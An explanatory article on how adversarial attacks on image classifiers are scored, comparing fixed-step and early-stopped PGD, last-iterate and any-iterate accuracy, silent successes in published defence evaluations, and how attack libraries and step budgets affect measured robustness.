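# Comparing adversarial defences fairly: attacks with a fixed number of steps and attacks that stop early

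## What an attack on a defence measures

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, gives each class a score, and answers with the highest-scoring class. Researchers have known since about 2013 that a small, carefully chosen change to the picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make the answer wrong. The changed picture is called an adversarial example. A defence is a change to the classifier, or to its training, meant to prevent such errors. Researchers test a defence with an attack, a program that searches for adversarial examples near each test picture, and count the pictures on which the search fails. That count depends on the defence, but also on how the search ran and when it ended.

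### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. Given an input x with true label y, a measure of distance and a small number ε, another input x′ is an adversarial example for x if it lies within distance ε of x and the classifier does not label it y. Many papers also require that the classifier labels x correctly. ε is called the perturbation budget, and it is the largest change the attack may make. The definition assumes that a change this small does not alter the true class, so a changed picture of a frog still shows a frog, and any other label is an error.

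Distance here means the length of the change δ = x′ − x in some norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A photograph of a frog from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 3,072 numbers, each on a scale of 0 to 255 (or 0 to 1, after division by 255). With ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, an attack may change all of these numbers at once, each by up to 8 levels in either direction. A value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128.

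A limit ε is meaningful only when the norm is specified. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public ranking of robust models, sets the CIFAR-10 limits at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8 levels meets the ℓ∞ limit, but the change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far over the ℓ2 limit. Changing a single value by 100 levels gives an ℓ2 length of about 0.39, which meets the ℓ2 limit, but the change exceeds the ℓ∞ limit.

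Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within ε. The frog counts only if the classifier answers "frog" on every picture in the permitted box. In whole levels, each of the picture's 3,072 values has 17 possible settings, so the box contains 17 to the power 3,072 pictures, a number with 3,780 digits. Nobody can try them all, and Croce and colleagues point out that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard (no one knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows) even for networks with one layer. So researchers search only part of the box.

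### Projected gradient descent, two steps by hand

The most common search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It assumes an attacker with full access to the network. The attacker picks a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the true label, and computes its gradient with respect to the input, which gives for each pixel value the direction in which the loss rises. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this update for ℓ∞:

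xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ]

The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus, for each pixel value, and α is the step size, so a step normally moves every value by exactly α. The projection Π moves any value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the valid pixel range, to the nearest permitted value. The attack starts at either the original picture or a random point in the box and repeats this step T times, where T is the iteration budget.

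Suppose a picture has just two pixels, with values (100, 50) on the 0–255 scale, and let ε = 8 and α = 5. Let the classifier be a very simple one. It computes a margin

m = 61 + (second value) − (first value)

and answers correctly only while m is above zero. At the start m is 11. The loss rises as m falls, so the gradient is positive for the first pixel and negative for the second.

The first step moves the picture to (105, 45). Both values are within 8 of their starting values, so the projection changes nothing. The margin is now 1, and the classifier still classifies the picture correctly.

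Step two moves it to (110, 40). Both values are now 10 away from their original values, which is too far, so the projection pulls them back to (108, 42). The margin is −5, so the classifier is wrong and the attack has found an adversarial example.

With T = 1 the attack would have failed, and the picture would have counted as robust even though the adversarial example existed. With a smaller step of α = 2, the attack needs three steps to get the margin below zero, so T = 2 would not be enough.

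The attack's result is easy to check for this toy classifier because the margin is a linear function of the two values. Its lowest point in the box is therefore at a corner, and PGD reached that corner. The same check does not work for a deep network because its loss surface is curved, and the gradient at one point may be a poor guide to the loss a few levels away.

### Why the result is an upper bound

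A successful attack on an input finds a permitted picture that the classifier gets wrong, which proves that the input should not count towards the robust accuracy. A failed attack does not prove that the input is robust, because the search may have missed such a picture. Every truly robust input survives any attack, but some survivors may not be robust, so the accuracy under attack is always at least as high as the true robust accuracy.

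The upper bound that an attack gives on robust accuracy can be loose. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on examples made by PGD, a defence they call adversarial training. The network scored 87.3% on clean pictures. At ε = 8 levels, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a single large gradient step, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Its robust accuracy was the same in all three tests and is at most 45.8%, so the single-step bound was too high by at least 10.3 percentage points.

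*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examines published defences, reports a worse case. One defence combined several networks and was also tested on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01. PGD lowered its accuracy to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. Using more than 250 steps made no difference, so the attack appeared to have converged. But repeating it three times per picture lowered accuracy to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted picture that the network already gets wrong and moves along the decision boundary towards the clean one, lowered accuracy to 0% after a few repeats.

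Sometimes an attack fails because the model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples, even though such examples exist. This is called gradient masking. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) took a published CIFAR-10 model and divided its output scores by 10, 100 and 1,000. Dividing all the scores by the same number cannot change which is highest, so the model's answers on every input and its true robust accuracy stayed the same. On the original scores, the model was so confident that the usual loss had a gradient of zero for almost every pixel value, and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. On the rescaled scores, the same attack found adversarial examples for many more images.

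Such cases are common. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, their fixed set of four attacks, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop was over 10%. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) explicitly labels its figures as upper bounds, and for one classifier of handwritten digits, the bounds from PGD and its own attack differ by over 22%.

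So when two valid attacks on one defence give different accuracies, the lower one is the better estimate. Carlini and colleagues say that if a paper claimed 99% and a later attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 80%, later work should cite 80%, and that the 99% was wrong. For an attack to be valid, the pictures it finds must lie within the ε and the norm that the defence claims to withstand, and the complete defence must misclassify them. If a paper claims robustness to ℓ2 changes up to 1.5, an example at 1.6 does not refute the claim.

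Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for a given input, that no adversarial example exists within ε. Croce and colleagues leave it out of their ranking because the bound is often far too low, especially for models that were not trained for certification.

Suppose defence A scores 50% under attack and defence B scores 45%. These scores are upper bounds, so each true value could be anywhere from zero to the score, and A may well be the weaker defence if the attack was poorly suited to it. The gap between two upper bounds is informative only when there is reason to think that both are about equally tight.

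### Two problems an attack can solve

PGD as described looks for the worst picture inside a fixed box. Written out, it tries to

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where x + δ must also be a valid picture. Other attacks turn this round and look for the nearest mistake. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write that second problem as

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to the classifier getting x + δ wrong,

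again with x + δ a valid picture. No ε appears. These are minimum-norm attacks, and an early one, *DeepFool* (2015), even defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change that alters the label.

In the two-pixel example, the two problems have different answers. Within ε = 8, the loss is highest at (108, 42), the corner where PGD ended up. The smallest ℓ∞ change that causes an error is 5.5, at (105.5, 44.5), on the decision boundary. We can use the highest-loss point to check whether the picture is robust at ε = 8, but the smallest change gives us the result for every ε, since the picture is robust below 5.5 and not robust from 5.5 up. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) gives this as the reason to prefer minimum-norm attacks for evaluation, since one run yields the accuracy at any perturbation budget. Fixed-ε attacks can provide the same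 information with more computation. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) runs them repeatedly on each input, using a binary search to find the smallest ε at which they succeed.

A minimum-norm attack also gives an upper bound, because it returns a distance at which it found an error, and the true minimum is equal or smaller. Scionis and colleagues note that a weak attack returns distances that are too long, which again makes the defence look better than it is.

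Whether an attack should continue after the first error depends on its aim. If the aim is to maximise the loss, continuing can help, because a picture deeper inside the wrong class has a higher loss. If the aim is to minimise the perturbation, continuing can also help, but the attack has to move back towards the original picture. If the aim is only to count broken pictures at a given ε, the attack can stop at the first error inside the box.

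### Three things called a budget

The word "budget" turns up for three quantities, and papers do not always say which they mean.

The perturbation budget ε limits how far an attack may move the input. For each input, the iteration budget T limits how many steps the attack may take, and the query budget Q limits how many passes through the network it may use, counting both forward passes (which compute the scores) and backward passes (which compute the gradient). Plain PGD needs one of each per step, so 20 steps take about 40 queries, and five restarts from random points bring the total to about 200. Attacks with the same T can therefore differ widely in Q.

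Of the three, only ε is part of the definition of robust accuracy, so changing it changes what is being measured. T and Q only limit the search. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that slowing the search does not make a defence more robust, even if finding adversarial examples takes ten seconds instead of one. Carlini and colleagues add that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. T is also not a good measure of an attack's strength on its own. Croce and Hein found that the loss in ordinary PGD levels off after a few steps unless the step size is extremely small, so a large T may add very little.

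The most inconsistently used term is "fixed budget". In *AttackBench*, a benchmark that ranks attacks, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) use "FixedBudget" for attacks with a fixed ε, as opposed to minimum-norm attacks. Croce and Hein use "budget" for the number of iterations, so their readers would take a fixed budget to mean a fixed number of steps. The symbols also differ between papers. In Scionis and colleagues, T is the most queries any one attack may make and Q is the total for a whole set of attacks. "Fixed-step attack" is a safer name when the number of steps is constant.

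### Running all the steps, or stopping early

A fixed-step attack always takes all T steps. An early-stopped attack ends sooner if some condition is met, usually the classifier's first error.

On the two-pixel picture, with α = 2 and T = 10, the fixed-step attack goes on to the corner at (108, 42) and stays there, with a perturbation of size 8. The early-stopped attack halts after three steps at (106, 44), with a perturbation of size 6. The picture counts as broken under both attacks, but they give different average perturbation sizes. On a real network, an attack can pass through an input that the network misclassifies and end on one that it classifies correctly. The count of broken pictures then also depends on whether the evaluator checks only the last input or every input along the path.

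Papers often report both fixed-step accuracy and perturbation size. *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues, 2018) proposes a defence that pushes a network's internal representations into fewer dimensions. It reports the network's accuracy under PGD with 7 or 20 steps at several values of ε, and separately the average perturbation needed to make the network err on more than 99% of the examples.

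Four stopping conditions are in use, and an attack may combine them, most often with T as a ceiling on one of the others.

- **All T steps done.** Mądry and colleagues used this rule for their 7-step and 20-step results. A cap on queries works in much the same way: Cinà and colleagues halt any attack that exceeds Q and keep the best adversarial example it has found.
- **First misclassification.** The attack ends at the first permitted input that the classifier gets wrong. AutoAttack applies the same idea between attacks, and passes on to the next one only the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break.
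- **A target perturbation size reached.** An attack with no ε of its own lets the change grow and gives up at a set length. Carlini and colleagues allow a related rule for scoring, under which any adversarial example beyond a threshold counts as a failure, provided that the authors state the threshold.
- **No further progress.** The attack ends when the loss stops rising. Mądry and colleagues did this in a study of the loss surface, with 100,000 random starts around each of a handful of pictures. The rule adapts T to the input, but a flat loss can also mean that the search is stuck.

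## Choosing which input on the attack's path is scored

A PGD run of T steps produces one image after each step, in addition to the starting image. Last-iterate scoring tests the classifier only on the final image. Any-iterate scoring tests it on all of them, including the starting image, and counts the input as broken if the classifier gets any permitted image wrong. Both scores can be computed from the same run, and on some defences they differ by more than 20 percentage points.

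### Instantaneous and cumulative accuracy

Sanyal and colleagues noticed the difference because two of their own results were inconsistent. In one experiment, they added perturbation for a fixed number of steps and plotted accuracy against the average size of the change. In another, they kept updating each picture until the classifier made a mistake. The second attack fooled the classifier on more pictures, with smaller changes. They suspected that the stopping rule caused this, and defined two accuracies to check.

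Take m test pictures. Let wᵢ(k) be 1 if the classifier's label for picture i after k steps differs from its label for the clean picture, and 0 if the two labels agree. Then

instantaneous accuracy: I(k) = 1 − (1/m) Σᵢ wᵢ(k)

cumulative accuracy: C(k) = 1 − (1/m) Σᵢ max( wᵢ(1), …, wᵢ(k) )

Instantaneous accuracy uses only the label at step k. Cumulative accuracy counts a picture as broken from the first step at which its label changes, even if the label later changes back. At k = T, these are nearly the same as last-iterate and any-iterate scoring, respectively.

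Both formulas compare the prediction under attack with the clean prediction, not with the true label. If the classifier labels a picture of a frog "deer" before and throughout the attack, the picture counts as accurate. If the attack changes the label to "frog", which is correct, the picture counts as an error. The formulas therefore measure how stable the predicted labels are, and even a classifier with poor clean accuracy scores 100% before the attack.

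The cumulative figure gives an accuracy in the usual sense if wᵢ(k) is 1 when the label after k steps is not the true label, and the maximum starts at step 0. Step 0 is included because a change of zero is permitted. With an attack that starts from the clean picture, this lowers the cumulative figure by the share of pictures that were wrong from the start and never changed label. That share cannot exceed the clean error rate, which is about 5% for the CIFAR-10 networks of Sanyal and colleagues. The correction is small here, but it can be larger than the gap between two defences. Everything below uses the true label.

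Sanyal and colleagues ran two attacks, both with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, on a network trained with their low-rank method. The first was the ordinary iterated sign step. The second targets, at every step, the class to which the network currently assigns the lowest probability. For each attack they plotted both accuracies against the number of steps.

The cumulative curve can never rise, but the instantaneous curve went up as well as down, fell more slowly, and seemed to settle far above the cumulative one. Many of the pictures that had their original label at the end of the run had therefore lost it earlier. Sanyal and colleagues concluded that an attack with a fixed number of steps is significantly weaker than one that stops on success.

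That evidence is a pair of plots for one network at one setting. It shows that the effect exists and can be large, but not how common it is. The setting may also have contributed to the effect. Ten steps of 0.01 in one direction move a pixel to the limit of 0.1, so in a longer run many pixels will be at the edge of the permitted box most of the time.

### Why the cumulative figure is never higher

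The proof takes one line per picture. A maximum over a list is at least as large as any entry in the list, so

wᵢ(k) ≤ max( wᵢ(0), …, wᵢ(k) ).

Averaging over the pictures keeps the inequality, and subtracting from 1 reverses it, which gives C(k) ≤ I(k). The two are equal only when every picture misclassified at an earlier step is still misclassified at step k. The list also grows with k, so C(k + 1) ≤ C(k), whereas I(k) can rise or fall as k increases.

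The gap, I(k) − C(k), is the share of pictures that the classifier gets right at step k but got wrong at some earlier step.

None of this yet makes C(k) the better estimate of robust accuracy. For that, let R be the true robust accuracy. A picture that counts towards R is one the classifier gets right everywhere in the permitted box, and so at every step of any attack that stays inside the box. Hence

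R ≤ C(k) ≤ I(k).

If every picture counted is permitted and the model is deterministic, both figures are upper bounds, and the cumulative one is at least as tight as the other.

PGD meets the first condition by projecting after each step, provided the code is correct. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent* (2025) describes attack code in which perturbations accumulated past the stated limit of 8/255. A second implementation, which tracked the size of the perturbation, exposed the error when it could not reproduce the reported attacks. With such code the evaluator may count pictures from outside the box, and C(k) can drop below R. Last-iterate scoring does not prevent this, because the last picture may also lie outside the box. Minimum-norm attacks routinely go outside any given ε. In both cases the evaluator should measure the change in each picture before counting it.

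The second condition matters because a wrong answer proves something about a picture only if the classifier would give the same answer for that picture again. A model with random outputs may misclassify one picture in a long chain by chance, and then the argument fails.

Any-iterate scoring lets the attacker pick the best of T + 1 pictures after seeing how the classifier answered. This is fair for the attacker assumed here, who has full access to the network and can run it on every picture and keep one that works. An attacker who prepares pictures on a different network and gets a single try at the real one has to choose a picture in advance, so the evaluator should score that picture. The result then describes what that attacker can do, whereas robust accuracy depends on whether the box contains any picture that the network misclassifies.

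### An example in which the ranking reverses

Suppose an evaluator attacks defence A on ten pictures, with T = 6. The classifier gets all ten right before the attack.

| Pictures | Steps at which the classifier is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 to 6 |
| 4 | 3 to 6 |
| 5 | 5 and 6 |
| 6 | 2 and 3 |
| 7 | 3 |
| 8, 9 and 10 | none |

Seven pictures are wrong at some step, and five are wrong at the last. Step by step, the two accuracies are:

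| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous | 90% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Cumulative | 90% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

Defence A's accuracy is 50% under last-iterate scoring and 30% under any-iterate scoring. Scoring all the pictures at step 3, where accuracy is lowest, would still give 40%, because the attack had not yet broken picture 5. By the time it did, pictures 6 and 7 were classified correctly again.

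Suppose the same attack runs on defence B with twenty pictures. B misclassifies eleven at the last step and twelve at one or more steps, so it scores 45% by last-iterate scoring and 40% by any-iterate scoring.

| | Last-iterate | Any-iterate |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 50% | 30% |
| Defence B | 45% | 40% |

A leads by 5 points under the last-iterate rule and trails by 10 under the any-iterate rule. The last-iterate ranking is unsupported, because the same run already proves that A's robust accuracy on its pictures is at most 30%. The any-iterate ranking is better supported but still provisional, since a stronger attack might bring B below 30%.

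Mixing the rules would be worse than using either one throughout. If the paper that proposes A reports 50% under last-iterate scoring and compares it with a published 40% for B under any-iterate scoring, A seems to lead by 10 points.

### How a wrong answer becomes right again

After an attack has made a classifier misclassify a picture, later steps can make the classification correct again, even though each step is meant to make the classifier do worse. This can happen in several ways.

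An attack can step past the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose that only one pixel matters, with value 100, and let ε = 8 and α = 5. The loss is highest at 106 and falls on both sides, and the classifier is wrong only between 104 and 107. The first step moves the pixel to 105, where the classifier is wrong. The loss still rises towards 106, so the second step moves the pixel to 110, and the projection brings it back to 108, where the classifier is right. At 108 the loss rises in the other direction, so the third step moves the pixel to 103, where the classifier is also right. The attack then alternates between 108 and 103 for as long as it runs. If only the last iterate is scored, this picture counts as robust for every T from 2 upwards, even though the classifier was wrong after the first step.

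The projection partly causes this. Without it, the second step would land on 110 and the third on 105, which is wrong again. On a full picture, the projection shortens the step only for pixels that have reached the limit, so the picture moves in a different direction from the one the attack computed.

Smaller steps would also have worked in this example. With α = 1 the attack reaches 106 and stays there.

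In the least-likely-class attack that Sanyal and colleagues ran, the target class can change between steps. Each step moves the picture towards the class that currently has the lowest probability. As that class becomes more probable, another becomes the least likely, and the next step moves towards that one instead. Their statement of the rule does not exclude the true class, so if the attack makes "frog" the least likely label for a picture of a frog, the next step moves the picture towards "frog".

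Finally, the loss is not the same thing as the error. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Suppose the probabilities for frog, deer and truck are 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. The classifier answers "deer", and the loss is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92. A further step changes them to 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. The loss has risen to about 1.02, so the step did what it was meant to do, and the answer is "frog". It follows that keeping the picture with the highest loss is not a safe way to keep a successful one. The evaluator has to check the labels. (A loss that subtracts the true class's score from the highest score of any other class avoids this particular problem, because it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong.)

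### Stopping at the first success, or running on and keeping it

To avoid losing a success, the attack can either stop as soon as the classifier is wrong or take all T steps and save a successful picture along the way. Both methods give the same accuracy.

If both versions start from the same picture and use the same step rule and the same T, they produce the same pictures up to the first error. If that error comes at step j, the first version stops there with a success, and the second keeps the same picture. If no error comes by step T, both fail. So both versions break the same starting pictures, and both give an accuracy of C(T).

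In practice, the two attacks also have to use the same random numbers. Code that drops pictures from a batch once the attack succeeds on them may draw different random starting points for the rest, so the two counts can differ slightly by chance.

In the ten-picture example, the early-stopped attack takes 36 steps in all, and the fixed-step attack takes 60. Early stopping saves steps only on pictures that break, so it saves the most steps on weak defences.

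Without early stopping, any-iterate scoring needs no more computation than last-iterate scoring. PGD already makes a forward pass at each step, and that pass gives the label. Only the picture after the final step needs a further forward pass, which last-iterate scoring also needs.

The two versions of the attack also return different pictures, as the previous section's two-pixel example showed. The early-stopped attack's picture was closer to the original, but the fixed-step attack's picture was misclassified more strongly, with a margin of −5 compared with −1. Average perturbation sizes from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

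How confidently a model misclassifies a picture matters when the picture must also fool a second model. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, re-ran the evaluation of a defence that compresses each picture as a JPEG before classifying it. The original evaluation had used DeepFool, which looks for the nearest error, on the network without compression, then tested the resulting pictures on the defended network. Most of them failed to fool it, and accuracy stayed at 74% or more. Pintor and colleagues attributed this to DeepFool not seeking a confident error. They then used PGD to maximise confidence and approximated the gradient of the compression step, and accuracy fell to about 1%. Because they made both changes at once, the drop does not measure the effect of confidence alone.

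Either version works for measuring robust accuracy on a single deterministic model. If the images will be used to attack another model, it makes sense to continue the attack after it first succeeds and keep the successful image that the classifier gets wrong with the most confidence.

### Silent success in published evaluations

Pintor and colleagues give a test for this problem that an evaluator can run on each picture. Their "silent success" indicator equals 1 when the attack returns a picture that is not adversarial although an earlier picture on its path was, and 0 otherwise. Its average over the test set is the gap I(T) − C(T).

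They applied this indicator and five others to the original evaluations of seven published image defences, using 100 test pictures for each. Other researchers had already shown most of these evaluations to be wrong. They found silent success in two of the seven evaluations and in a separate test of a malware detector.

| Defence | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Silent successes |
|---|---|---|
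| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 23% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 33% |
| MalConv (malware detector) | 26% | 12% |

The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly between nearby pictures. The original attack was PGD with 50 steps of 0.003 and ε = 0.031, and it was scored on its last picture. Of the 67 pictures that the network still classified correctly at the end, 23 had been misclassified at an earlier step, so any-iterate scoring of the same run would have given an accuracy of 44%.

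Pintor and colleagues lowered accuracy by 58 percentage points, to 9%, by changing the scoring rule, averaging the gradient over 2,000 random points near the picture, and running more steps. The scoring rule by itself accounts for 23 of the 58 percentage points.

The second defence applies a random transformation to each picture before classifying it. Its share of silent successes, 33%, is larger than its accuracy, which cannot happen when a deterministic model is scored once. This is probably because the randomness lets the same picture be classified correctly on one pass and incorrectly on the next. The 33% is therefore not a clean measure of the successes that last-iterate scoring missed. The defence's accuracy fell to 0% after a similar set of corrections.

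MalConv is a neural network that reads the bytes of a Windows program and decides whether it is malicious. The attack changes the file's structure but not what the program does. Based on the reported shares, any-iterate scoring would have given 14%, while the evaluation gave 26%.

Pintor and colleagues also attacked an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, using 100 PGD steps of size 0.03, nearly as large as ε. Neither network showed any silent success, and their accuracies under attack were 0% and 48%. So large steps do not cause the problem on their own. It appeared on the image defences with an irregular or random loss, but not on these two networks, whose gradients guided the attack well.

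If this pattern holds more widely, scoring the last iterate barely changes the measured robustness of an adversarially trained network but adds many points to that of a defence with noisy gradients. The defence with noisy gradients can then rank above the adversarially trained network without being more robust. The evidence in this set comes from a few models tested on 100 inputs each, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

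### The exchange over Sabre

Perturbation added after an attack succeeds has also been used to argue for a defence. Iterative attacks did surprisingly little against Sabre, a defence accepted at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The Sabre paper explained this by saying that such attacks keep perturbing a picture after the classifier has got it wrong.

The effect they appealed to is real, as the experiment of Sanyal and colleagues shows, but it cannot count in a defence's favour. If the classifier was wrong at step 3, an adversarial example exists, even if the classifier is right at step 20. The explanation is also easy to test by keeping the pictures that fooled the classifier at any step and recomputing its accuracy. If late perturbation was the only problem, accuracy under the iterative attack will drop.

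Carlini (2024) answered a related claim in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*. The Sabre paper reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack, and attributed the increase to the defence removing noise from its inputs. Carlini replied that, in that case, an attack that returns the picture unchanged would be stronger than those in the Sabre paper, since it leaves accuracy at 83%. Because returning the picture unchanged is a weak attack, the Sabre paper's attacks were weaker still.

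His point can be turned into a scoring rule. If the evaluator includes step 0, the clean picture, in any-iterate scoring, accuracy under attack can never exceed clean accuracy, because every picture misclassified at the start still counts as an error. This rules out a result such as 94% accuracy under attack against 83% clean accuracy. Last-iterate scoring can produce such a result, which is a sign that the attack is failing.

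Carlini found a second impossible figure in the paper, an accuracy of over 60% on the MNIST handwritten digits at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so every pixel is within 0.5 of mid-grey, and an attack can turn any digit into the same plain grey square. A classifier can give that square only one of the ten labels, so no correct evaluation can report an accuracy above about 10%.

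Carlini traced the high accuracy to the evaluation code, which put a wrapper around the defence's preprocessing step that replaced the true gradient with an approximation. Evaluators use such wrappers when a component has no usable gradient, but this component did not need one. When Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line, accuracy fell to 0%. He did not change the rule for stopping the attack or for choosing the picture to score, so late perturbation was not what had kept accuracy high.

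The authors then released new code with an added component, and Carlini broke it with another one-line change. In May 2024 they sent a third version, and he broke it by commenting out one line.

The case also shows the limit of any-iterate scoring, which can recover only successes that an attack reached and then lost. When the gradients are wrong, the attack may never reach any.

### What the attack libraries return

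Most evaluators call PGD from a library, so the library's code determines which picture comes back. Pintor and colleagues checked the four most-used Python libraries and found that PGD returned the last picture in all of them, even when that picture was not adversarial and an earlier one had been. They also checked AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of four attacks, which behaves differently.

| Software | Version | Picture returned |
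|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 4.0.0 | the last |
| ART (Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) | 1.11.0 | the last |
| Foolbox | 3.3.3 | the last |
| Torchattacks | 3.2.6 | the last |
| AutoAttack | not stated | a successful one if found, otherwise the original |

AutoAttack's rule is harmless when the evaluator scores the same model that was attacked, but it causes a problem in transfer attacks. If AutoAttack fails on the stand-in model, it returns the clean picture, and the evaluator then tests the real defence on that unperturbed picture.

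These versions date from around 2022, and later releases may differ. The Torchattacks source code in the online documentation still behaved the same way in July 2026. By default, its PGD starts from a random point and takes 10 steps of 2/255 within ε = 8/255. At each step the code computes the class scores, the loss and the gradient, moves the picture and clips it. It never compares the scores with the label, and after the last step it returns the picture without classifying it.

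The Foolbox 2.3.0 documentation page *Gradient-based attacks* lists an option, return_early, that stops a run as soon as it finds an adversarial input. In version 3.0.2, the ℓ2 form of PGD has settings for the step size, the number of steps and the random start, but no such option. An evaluator who relied on early stopping in the old version and then upgraded could get higher accuracies for the same defence from an attack of the same name.

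The description "PGD with 20 steps, from Foolbox" is not enough for readers to tell which input was scored. Including the version number helps, but stating the rule for choosing the input is better.

Pintor and colleagues propose fixing this with a wrapper around the attack that records the best picture seen so far and returns it. An evaluator can also check what an installed library does by attacking the one-pixel classifier described above, with the random start switched off and T = 3. A library that keeps successes returns 105, and one that returns the last picture returns 103.

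## Choosing the number of steps and when to stop

Under any-iterate scoring, accuracy can never rise as an attack takes more steps. If the iteration budget T is too small, the evaluation therefore overstates the defence's robustness, by an amount that differs between defences.

### How far the attack can travel

Each step of an ℓ∞ attack changes a pixel value by at most α, so T steps from the clean image can change it by at most αT. With seven steps of 1/255, that is 7/255. If the stated budget ε is 8/255, the attack cannot reach it, and the projection has no effect. The run would be the same with ε = 80/255. A reader who saw equal accuracies at 8/255 and 80/255 might credit the model, when the cause was that the attack took too few steps to reach either budget.

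The accuracy from such a run is an upper bound on robust accuracy at 8/255, but the attack has only searched the box for 7/255. An attack that starts from the clean image needs αT to be at least ε to reach the edge of the allowed region. The same condition holds for ℓ2 attacks whose steps have length α.

With a random start, each pixel value begins anywhere from 8 levels below its original to 8 levels above. Suppose the loss rises with the value. Seven steps of one level then bring the value to the upper limit only if it started at least one level above the original, which happens with probability 7/16, or about 44%. In general, the probability is αT/2ε, as long as αT is below 2ε. The attack can reach every corner of the box from every starting point only if αT is at least 2ε, which here means at least sixteen steps.

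A random start lets some values use the whole budget, but it does not make up for too few steps. If the gradient keeps the same sign, seven steps from the clean picture move every value 7 levels in the harmful direction. From a random start, the values end on average only about 5.5 levels from the original in that direction, because many of them start on the opposite side of it. The Torchattacks default of ten steps of 2/255 meets the stricter condition at ε = 8/255, since the steps total 20 levels and the condition requires 16.

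An attack with enough reach can still be weak if its step size is wrong, so the step size needs tuning as well. In the previous section's one-pixel example, steps of 5 levels took the attack past the inputs that the classifier got wrong, and taking more steps of that size did not help. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a tuning procedure that tries several step sizes over a range of step counts, with five restarts each. The procedure is repeated for every ε, because a smaller box usually needs a smaller step.

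### Raising T until accuracy stops falling

An attack has converged in the number of steps, T, when taking more steps no longer lowers the model's accuracy. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the number of steps until the curve goes flat, then doubling the number of steps to check that it stays flat. They expect attacks to need more steps when ε is larger and fewer when the step size is larger. Their 2019 guidance was that ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet (a large set of photographs) generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps if they have full access to the model. They also cite a case that needed a million steps.

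With any-iterate scoring, the evaluator can get the whole curve from one run by recording the step at which each image is first misclassified. The accuracy for any smaller T is then the share of images not yet misclassified by step T. But if an attack's step sizes depend on T, the evaluator has to run it again for each value of T.

A recent set of measurements shows how misleading a short run can be. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. They trained a simple classifier on top of each and used an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. A picture survived if the true class still scored higher than its closest rival on the clean picture. For one ordinary encoder, ViT-B/16, the share of surviving pictures fell like this:

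```
Steps    Surviving pictures (ViT-B/16)
  10     ██████████████████████████████  60%
  50     █████████  17%
 200     ████  8%
 500     ███  6%
```

The 50-step figure comes from a slightly different set of images and twice as many restarts, so the curve is approximate, but its overall shape is not in doubt. Half of the ten-step runs used steps of ε/4 and could travel 2.5ε, so distance was not the limit at ten steps either. The attack had not yet converged, and it had not quite converged even after 200 steps.

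Among the other encoders, DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 percentage points between 10 and 200 steps, and four encoders that had been made robust lost nothing. The figure after ten steps was therefore nearly final for some models and about 50 points too high for another. Comparing two defences at the same T is unfair if only one of the attacks has converged.

The ten-step figure did not predict the later loss. Across the 42 encoders, the rank correlation between the two was −0.006. Huang and colleagues found a better predictor in the same short run, which they call drift. They compared three drops in the margin between the true class and its rival: the drop that the gradient at the clean picture predicts for a single full-size step, the drop that this step actually causes, and the drop after ten steps. Drift is the ten-step drop minus the actual single-step drop, divided by the predicted drop.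 If the three drops are 4, 3 and 5, the drift is (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5.

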